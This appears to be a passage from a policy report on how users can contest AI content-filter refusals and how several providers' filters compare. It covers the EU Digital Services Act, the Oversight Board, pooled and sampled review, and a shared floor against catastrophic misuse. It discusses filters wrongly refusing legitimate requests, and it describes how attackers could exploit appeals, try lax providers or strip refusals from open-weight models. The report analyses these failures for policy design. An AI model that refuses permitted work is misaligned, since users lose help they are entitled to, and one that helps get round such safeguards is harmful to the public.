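The Centre's funding is a possible conflict of interest. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*, the Centre started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds. But its decisions don't suggest that it favours Meta, since it overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it could review and 49% of TikTok's.

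An outside reviewer of AI filters would need to see the blocked request, which is often more private than a public post. Providers and their business customers would have to keep the request long enough for an appeal, and users would have to agree to let the reviewer read it.

### Which AI services the Act covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings its search feature under the Digital Services Act's rules for the largest services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with these additional rules. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it is the first AI chatbot to receive this classification.

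| Service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's web search | Very large search engine, with extra duties from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT's ordinary chat | In OpenAI's reports under the Act, but the extra duties may not apply |
| Custom versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's developer forum | In OpenAI's reports under the Act |
| Claude.ai | Some features covered, with too few EU users for the extra duties at the last count |

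Besides the yearly audits, the extra duties include risk assessments and data access for outside researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT has more users in the EU than the 159.1 million who use its search. They think OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the ordinary chat, as a system related to the search engine, but the Commission hasn't said so.

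None of this gives the pharmacist a right to appeal. The Act's rules on complaints and out-of-court bodies apply to online platforms (services that spread users' content to the public), not to search engines. Someone whose custom version of ChatGPT disappears from OpenAI's public catalogue has a much better claim, because that catalogue works like a platform. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI promises only that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions.

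The rules on statements of reasons also fit refused answers poorly, because they concern information that a user provided, and a refused answer is text that the provider's model never wrote. A ban for what someone typed into a chatbot is closer to what the rules describe, though it is still uncertain whether they apply to a private chat.

Anthropic acknowledges in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai. It reported that its EU user count for the six months to October 2025 was well below the 45 million threshold for the Act's extra duties. That count may be out of date because AI use has grown fast.

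### The Oversight Board's few decisions

The Oversight Board gives Meta's users a stronger decision than the EU bodies do, but very few appeals lead to one. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on particular posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, 33% more than in the year before, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65 cases, Meta reversed its own decision after the Board selected the case but before the Board ruled.

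The Board is more useful for the sixth step, correction. By its count, Meta had carried out, begun or claimed to be already doing 74% of its 317 recommendations since 2021. For example, Meta had removed more content over "shaheed", an Arabic word that roughly means "martyr", than over any other word. It treated the word as praise whenever people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. After the Board objected, Meta began to allow the word in some contexts.

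The Board's staff then found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. This is a before-and-after comparison, so news events could explain some of the rise. But a rule change like this helps people who never appealed, which thousands of separate reversals would not have done.

The Oversight Board first ruled on an account ban in 2026, after Meta referred the case of an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Users still can't appeal bans to the Board themselves. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Board approved the ban but set out principles that would suit AI providers equally well. It said that users should get detailed reasons for a ban, including any part that automation or a government request played, and a chance to explain in writing why the ban is wrong. It also said that people should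 review the difficult cases.

The Oversight Board's full decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, reports that many of the more than 750 people who sent in comments had received no explanation for their own bans or had found no way to appeal. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. The Board also found that two of Meta's pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, five violations on one and ten on the other, so even a user who received a true reason could not have been sure what the penalty should be.

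### Who appeals and who gives up

Reversing a ban can be worth weeks of effort, but reversing a single refusal almost never is. The pharmacist can reword the question in ten seconds, try another chatbot or look in a reference book. Someone who wants a flyer for Saturday's protest can't wait 65 days for it. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court required the censor to get a prompt ruling, whereas a filter leaves it to the user to contest a refusal. Few appeals against refusals are therefore not evidence that a provider's filter is accurate.

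The people who do appeal aren't typical of those the filter harms. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in only seven languages. The journalist in the Instagram case got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. A dissident may not want to use an account linked to their name to tell a company why they need a poem mocking their ruler.

These differences can make the filter less fair if the provider learns mainly from appeals. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1,000 requests from each of two groups. Group A appeals 10% of its blocks, group B appeals 2%, and every appeal succeeds. The provider sees 100 mistakes against A and 20 against B. If it first fixes the mistakes that are appealed most often, A's requests will get through more often while B's problems continue, and anyone who reads the appeal figures will think the filter wrongly blocked A more than B.

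### Pooled complaints and sampled review

In a pooled complaint, an organisation collects many similar decisions and contests them together. A society of toxicologists with 300 blocked questions could show a provider which words trigger its classifier, something no single member could do. Members would have to do little, and the society could withhold their names.

Civil society groups already do something close to this at Appeals Centre Europe. Three of them, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 hate speech disputes in which the Centre could review the content, and won 68% of them. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84%. Most of its cases concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or never checked. The Centre doesn't take forms in Slovak, yet Slovakia was among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, probably because of digiQ.

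The Centre still decides each dispute separately and makes no general findings about a platform's policy. The groups' evidence reached the European Commission only because the Centre submitted it for a report on systemic risks. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in these cases, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. An AI provider that accepted pooled complaints would need to promise a public answer about the rule itself by a fixed date.

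Pooling complaints also favours organised groups, much as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Those three groups, which all wanted content removed, account for nearly half of the cases in which the Centre reviewed a post that a platform had left up. Their complaints appear to have been justified, but a campaign group or a government's supporters could do the same to get a legitimate subject blocked. Reviewers should therefore judge pooled complaints against the written rule, however many people have signed them.

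In sampled review, the provider checks a random selection of its own decisions, whether or not anyone complained. The sample can therefore include decisions affecting users who gave up or never knew about a silent fallback. In the earlier example of a filter that handles 100 million requests, about 500,000 legitimate requests get flagged. If users appealed 1% of those flags, the provider would have 5,000 cases from its most persistent users. Reviewing 5,000 flags chosen at random would take about as long and would give a fair picture of all the flags.

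OpenAI said in its 2024 report that human raters periodically check the outputs of its moderation systems, but it gave no error rate from these checks.

Reviewing a sample is unlikely to help the pharmacist directly, because the chance that it includes any one user's request is tiny. But once reviewers find a faulty rule, the provider can correct it, run the new version on the flagged requests it still has, and tell the affected users that they can try again. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, so it could do this for mistakes from about the past month. A button that sends a blocked request to a slower, more accurate check could also give many users an answer within a minute. People would then need to review only a sample of those second decisions and every appeal against a ban.

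### Whether attackers could use appeals

If a provider explains exactly why it blocked a question about a toxin, and later reverses some blocks but not others, an attacker can learn more about what the filter blocks. But appeals are usually a poor way to probe a filter, because an appeal takes days, requires an account and brings the request to a reviewer's attention, while testing the filter directly takes seconds.

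Appeals create some risks that ordinary probing doesn't. A convincing liar might persuade a reviewer to release something dangerous. Someone could also use thousands of fake accounts to file appeals claiming that a certain kind of request is harmless, hoping the provider will retrain its classifier on the reversals. A provider can deal with the second risk by having another reviewer confirm each reversal before using it for training, and by counting many similar appeals from new accounts as one.

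For the most dangerous subjects, it makes sense to tell users less about why a request was blocked. A virologist might learn only that the biology classifier blocked the request, and a successful appeal might only let them apply for vetted access instead of getting an immediate answer. This burdens honest scientists, but it is reasonable where a mistake could help someone start an epidemic. It would not be reasonable for appeals over low-risk writing, such as a limerick.

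OpenAI warns that it may act against users who misuse its complaints process, such as by submitting clearly unfounded notices. Some deterrent is reasonable, but a vague threat may mostly deter honest people who depend on their accounts and are unsure whether they are right. Limiting how many appeals an account can have open at once would slow attackers down without penalizing people whose appeals fail.

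## One shared filter or several providers

The pharmacist in the earlier example could ask another chatbot, which would be quicker than any appeal but would work only if the second chatbot decided differently. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones, and a polyculture when they rely on different ones. A polyculture of filters helps people whose requests are blocked by mistake, but it also gives attackers more filters to try.

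### What more providers gain and lose

Suppose, for illustration, that each filter wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests and misses 5% of dangerous ones, and that anyone who gets a refusal tries every other provider.

| Arrangement | Legitimate requests blocked everywhere | Dangerous requests answered somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One shared filter | 10% | 5% |
| Two independent filters | 1% | 9.8% |
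| Three independent filters | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three filters, with half of decisions made by a shared component | about 5% | 9.6% |
| Ten independent filters | almost none | 40% |

If three independent filters each wrongly block 10% of legitimate requests, all three will block a given legitimate request only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a dangerous request fails only if all three catch it, which happens 85.7% of the time. If a shared component makes half of the decisions, the results fall halfway between those for one filter and those for three.

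Most of the benefit comes from adding a second provider, which lets through nine more of every 100 legitimate requests. A third lets through fewer than one more. The second and third each raise an attacker's chance of success by nearly five percentage points, so the case for two or three providers is much stronger than the case for ten.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on what the filter blocks. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million requests are harmful. Moving from one filter to three would let users get answers to about 9.9 million more legitimate requests and about 93 more harmful ones. The choice is easy if the harmful requests are for cruel poems, but it becomes hard if an answer to any of them could help someone start an epidemic.

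Attackers are also more likely than ordinary users to try every provider. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users and found that 82.4% had used at least two AI assistants and 52.9% at least three. If people like these tried up to three of the assistants they already use, about 2% of legitimate requests would fail at every one they tried. Over 80% of those failures would fall on the 18% who use only one.

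An attacker's chances depend mostly on the laxest provider. On one benchmark in Hasan and Biswas's tests, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrongly refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful prompts, and Qwen-2.5-7B to even fewer. If the models' errors were independent, someone who tried all three would succeed about 30% of the time, almost entirely because of DeepSeek.

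### How independent the errors are

Two filters can give different results purely by chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which affects its starting state and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the original. For 34% of posts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite results. With a second type of classifier the figure was 24%, and conflicts were more than twice as common for racist posts as for posts attacking women or men.

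The 34% figure counts every post on which any of the 35 versions disagreed. Any two of them disagreed on only 8.3% of posts, which implies that three picked at random would split on about 12%. The classifiers were also small, old models, and many of the posts came from collections designed to be hard to classify. Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who flips a coin. That criticism is fair for someone with a single provider, but someone with several can get a decision from another one.

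Filters from different companies can score the same content very differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.943 on Mistral's. For hateful sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. Different scores needn't produce different decisions, because companies can set different thresholds. But a business that changed suppliers and kept its old threshold could end up with a very different filter.

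Models from the same company can differ too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributes differences between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biology mainly to a classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus. A biologist could have avoided some false refusals by switching from Opus to Sonnet.

Other measurements suggest that language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best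 quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge this kind of result. Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their method can also understate correlation. When they applied it only to OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no correlation, because the method counted any question those models all got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared once they added other companies' models.

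The dispute matters less to the person whose request gets blocked. A pharmacologist who asks an expert question about snake venom gets no answer whether classifiers block it because it is hard or because their training data was copied. But the cause affects the remedy, since a provider with different training data could help if the problem is copying, while a hard question may need a reviewer who understands venom.

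Shared errors also make attacks harder. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that 15 of 21 pairs of safety monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than chance would predict. So the illustrative table's 14.3% is probably too high for three filters with those error rates, just as its 0.1% is probably too low.

Shared components and training data are one likely source of shared errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. The three filters with a shared component in the illustrative table would score about 50 on this measure. In the paper's experiments with credit and census data, systems trained on exactly the same examples generally scored higher than systems trained on different examples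 from the same source.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how often classifiers failed the same people. Image classifiers built separately from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers adapted from one shared model. An assessor therefore can't infer independence from a list of suppliers, and has to test for it by sending the same requests to each filter. The overlap in failures was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every filter fails.

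### Whether critics exaggerate the harm of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They mostly discuss hiring, where people usually fear that anyone the shared algorithm ranks low will never find work. They answer that the algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If two firms have one job each and three people apply, one person is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Firms that share a ranking can't both hire the top candidate, so one of them hires the runner-up.

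They also consider whether monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects, and find that it depends. A single test may be easier to game, but several different tests favour people with the time and money to prepare for them all.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. They describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms can each screen job applicants with their own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet if both use it, they can hire worse employees on average than if both had used their own, because two independent opinions contain more information than one. AI providers could make the same mistake if they all bought the most accurate classifier on the market. Firms using separate algorithms may also discover good candidates whom a single algorithm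 would keep screening out.

They reply that a single algorithm can combine many others. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates did best, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking came last. They acknowledge that such a combination may not be practical to build.

The argument about jobs doesn't work for filters, because refusing the pharmacist doesn't free up an answer for somebody else. A shared filter can therefore increase the number of people who get nothing. Chatbot answers are much more like film awards than jobs. Nothing stops every jury from honouring the same actor, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from awards.

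The argument about combining algorithms works better. Suppose the three providers in the illustrative example pooled their classifiers and blocked a request only when at least two flagged it. If errors were independent, the pooled filter would wrongly block 2.8% of legitimate requests and miss 0.7% of dangerous ones. With three separate filters, only 0.1% of legitimate requests would be blocked by all three providers, but 14.3% of dangerous ones would be answered by at least one. For requests for help with a pathogen, the pooled filter looks far better, although shared errors would reduce its advantage.

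Capture, which Hedden and Raghavan don't consider, is a greater danger with one filter because whoever changes its rules changes them for everyone. In the earlier example of a corrupt enforcer, deterring the favour took a penalty of $25 million. If three providers split the market equally, capturing one of them is worth at most a third as much, and the penalty needed falls to about $5 million. Capture would probably be worth even less than that third, because some users would leave the captured provider.

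Having more filters gives an interest group more targets. If each of three filters has an independent 10% chance of capture, there is a 27% chance that someone captures at least one but only a 0.1% chance that they capture all three. Capture of one or two is easier to tolerate because users can switch to another provider. Users can also compare what the providers allow. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture makes discrimination easier to detect because every outcome comes from one algorithm. That is true for an auditor who can inspect the algorithm, but an outsider without that access learns more from seeing two providers write a poem that a third refuses.

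Pooling three classifiers prevents someone who corrupts only one of them from blocking a request. It doesn't protect against someone who rewrites the definition of a forbidden category, because all three classifiers share that definition.

### Switching providers and running open models

The simplest way to choose among providers is to switch between them, and people already do. Switching works for some of the requests that matter most here, since Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick that the Oversight Board requested, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many. Businesses can automate the switch. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a proxy that forwards a conversation's history from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's when OpenAI's fails, so the user doesn't have to start again. A business could adapt this design to handle refusals.

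Switching providers is harder for the specialists who suffer most from false positives. A security firm that has passed Anthropic's checks doesn't automatically qualify for the looser rules OpenAI applies to customers it has vetted. Providers could make switching easier by accepting each other's vetting, but a customer wrongly approved by one would then have access to all of them.

Open-weight models give users more independence because a provider can't change a copy they have already downloaded. They also let outsiders undo a government's censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 answered questions on these subjects and reasoned roughly as well as the original. Outsiders couldn't have retrained a closed model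 such as Baidu's Ernie in this way.

The same openness lets people remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained without certain biology texts resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so this safeguard is also incomplete.

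### Filters that users choose

In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", software from independent companies that would sit between a social media platform and its users. Each user would choose a company to rank, label or hide posts. The group worried mainly about the platforms' power over political debate and wanted to spread that power among many companies. The lawyer Daphne Keller objected that competing services would each have to pay for the same expensive work, such as employing reviewers who understand a small language.

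The social network Bluesky has built something close to this. Labelling services mark posts as rude or sexual, for example, and users choose whether the app hides, warns about or shows posts with each label. According to *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), anyone can run such a service. Bluesky opened the system to outsiders on 15 March 2024, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 62 accounts that had announced themselves as labellers by 1 May.

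Many people are willing to run a filter, but getting users to adopt one is harder. Bluesky's own service applies by default, while users have to find and subscribe to the others, which *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) notes can limit their reach. The number of labellers is therefore a poor measure of how much power has moved away from the company.

A third party could offer a custom filter for AI answers fairly cheaply by writing a policy and having a general-purpose model apply it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how well Llama 4 and the Llama Guard classifier applied Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 followed the policy more closely, while Llama Guard often missed insults and profanity that the policy explicitly covered. A general model may therefore work better for a filter with unusual rules, though it costs more to run.

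However, Bluesky's labellers work on posts that already exist, so a user who disagrees with a label can usually still read the post. AI middleware can't supply a poem that a chatbot has refused to write. User-chosen filters could therefore only make AI models stricter, unless providers also offered a version that refuses very little.

### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed leaving some regulation to competing private companies. Applied to filters, their plan would work like this:

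1. The government sets the results it wants, such as maximum rates of dangerous answers and of false positives.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve these results.
3. Every AI provider has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

Hadfield and Clark think that private regulators would keep up with the technology better than a government agency, because they could pay for experts and would compete to find better methods. Their plan could also protect users from overblocking if the government included false positives among its targets.

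No government appears to regulate AI filters this way, so the evidence comes from other industries and from models. England and Wales regulate lawyers similarly: a public board oversees several front-line regulators, and some firms can choose among them. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed private bodies to certify AI developers, but it did not pass that year.

A 2023 game-theory model by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han suggests that if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid detection, and regulators have little reason to improve their methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

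The third step is the plan's weakest point. In Gujarat, letting factories choose their own auditors led to false reports, and a provider could likewise choose the most lenient regulator. Assigning regulators at random would prevent this but would also remove much of the competition that is supposed to make them better.

### How choice can fail

Several providers can act as one filter if they share components. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in 2020 of "content cartels", arrangements such as the shared terrorism database in which platforms decide together what to remove. She accepted that cooperation makes sense for some material, including child abuse images. But it can leave users unsure whom to blame and make a decision look more legitimate because the platforms made it together. AI providers could create a cartel by accident if they used the same classifier, bought labelled examples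 from the same contractor or trained their models on one another's answers.

Independent providers can still answer to the same government. Bluesky runs five country-specific labelling services to comply with demands from national authorities, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found that those for Germany, Turkey and Brazil had issued labels. In April 2025 Bluesky hid 72 accounts from users in Turkey at the government's request. Some independent apps on the same network didn't apply these labels, so users in Turkey could still see the accounts there. An order to those apps would have closed that gap. Similarly, applying Chinese rules on acceptable answers or American release controls to many companies doesn't make them harmless.

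Competition may also reward lax standards. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and can switch to a more generous one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that where the agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two larger agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

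Unlike investors who relied on bad ratings, people who get a lenient answer from an AI are usually its customers, and they are often right to want that answer. Pressure to be less strict is welcome when a filter blocks satire or questions about common medicines. But it is dangerous when the harm would fall on people who never used the product, as in an epidemic, because they can't protect themselves by choosing a stricter chatbot.

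### A narrow shared floor

One compromise is for every provider to enforce the same small set of rules against catastrophic misuse and to decide everything else for itself. A provider could still refuse to write profanity or give betting tips, but no common rule would require it to.

The floor has to stay small because each new category, however minor it may look, takes away users' chance to go elsewhere for everything it covers. With the illustrative numbers, if 2% of legitimate requests concern subjects under the floor, the shared filter wrongly blocks 10% of these, and three independent filters handle the rest, about 0.3% of all legitimate requests will be blocked everywhere. That figure rises to 1.1% if the floor covers 10% of requests, and to 5% if it covers 50%.

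Help making a pathogen more contagious is a good candidate for the floor. The potential harm is enormous, most people never need such help, and the few who do could apply for an exemption. Cyberattacks are a harder case, because defenders use the same exploits every day and small testing firms struggle to get exemptions. A cybersecurity rule might cover attacks on power grids or hospitals but leave ordinary vulnerability research to each provider. Copyright, insults and criticism of governments don't belong in the floor, because a wrong answer on these subjects can't cause a catastrophe.

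The film studios' use of Cleanfeed against piracy suggests that a narrow start isn't enough. Several rules could make a floor harder to extend:

- A law lists the categories, and only a new law can add one.
- Each category expires after two years unless its supporters show that the danger remains and that a narrower rule wouldn't work.
- Anyone who proposes a category publishes their reasons and their financial interest in it.
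- A separate classifier handles each category, so that adding a subject takes new data and testing.
- The law caps the share of all legitimate traffic that the floor may block.

The cap on wrongful refusals would do the most to stop quiet expansion, since staff can widen a filter without changing its written categories. China already limits wrongful refusals in its tests for AI models, so such a cap is feasible. If the cap were 0.2%, a filter at the limit would wrongly block about 100 of 50,000 randomly sampled legitimate requests, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.04 percentage points. Someone other than the body that runs the floor should take this sample.

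Providers can share a rule without sharing a classifier. Three providers could each use their own system to enforce the same ban on help with pathogens, which would make it harder to capture all of them through a single supplier. But an attacker could then try each in turn, so the protection would be only as strong as the laxest provider's filter. For the most dangerous requests, a pooled classifier that uses a majority vote seems better, if an outside body can inspect both the vote and the shared definitions.

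Whether providers share one filter or run their own, filtering will protect the public only while unfiltered models are much less useful to an attacker. A classifier on a company's servers can't check a model that somebody runs at home. For open-weight models, minimum protections would have to begin with the training data, and regulators would have to test each new model before its weights became public, because nobody can recall them afterwards.
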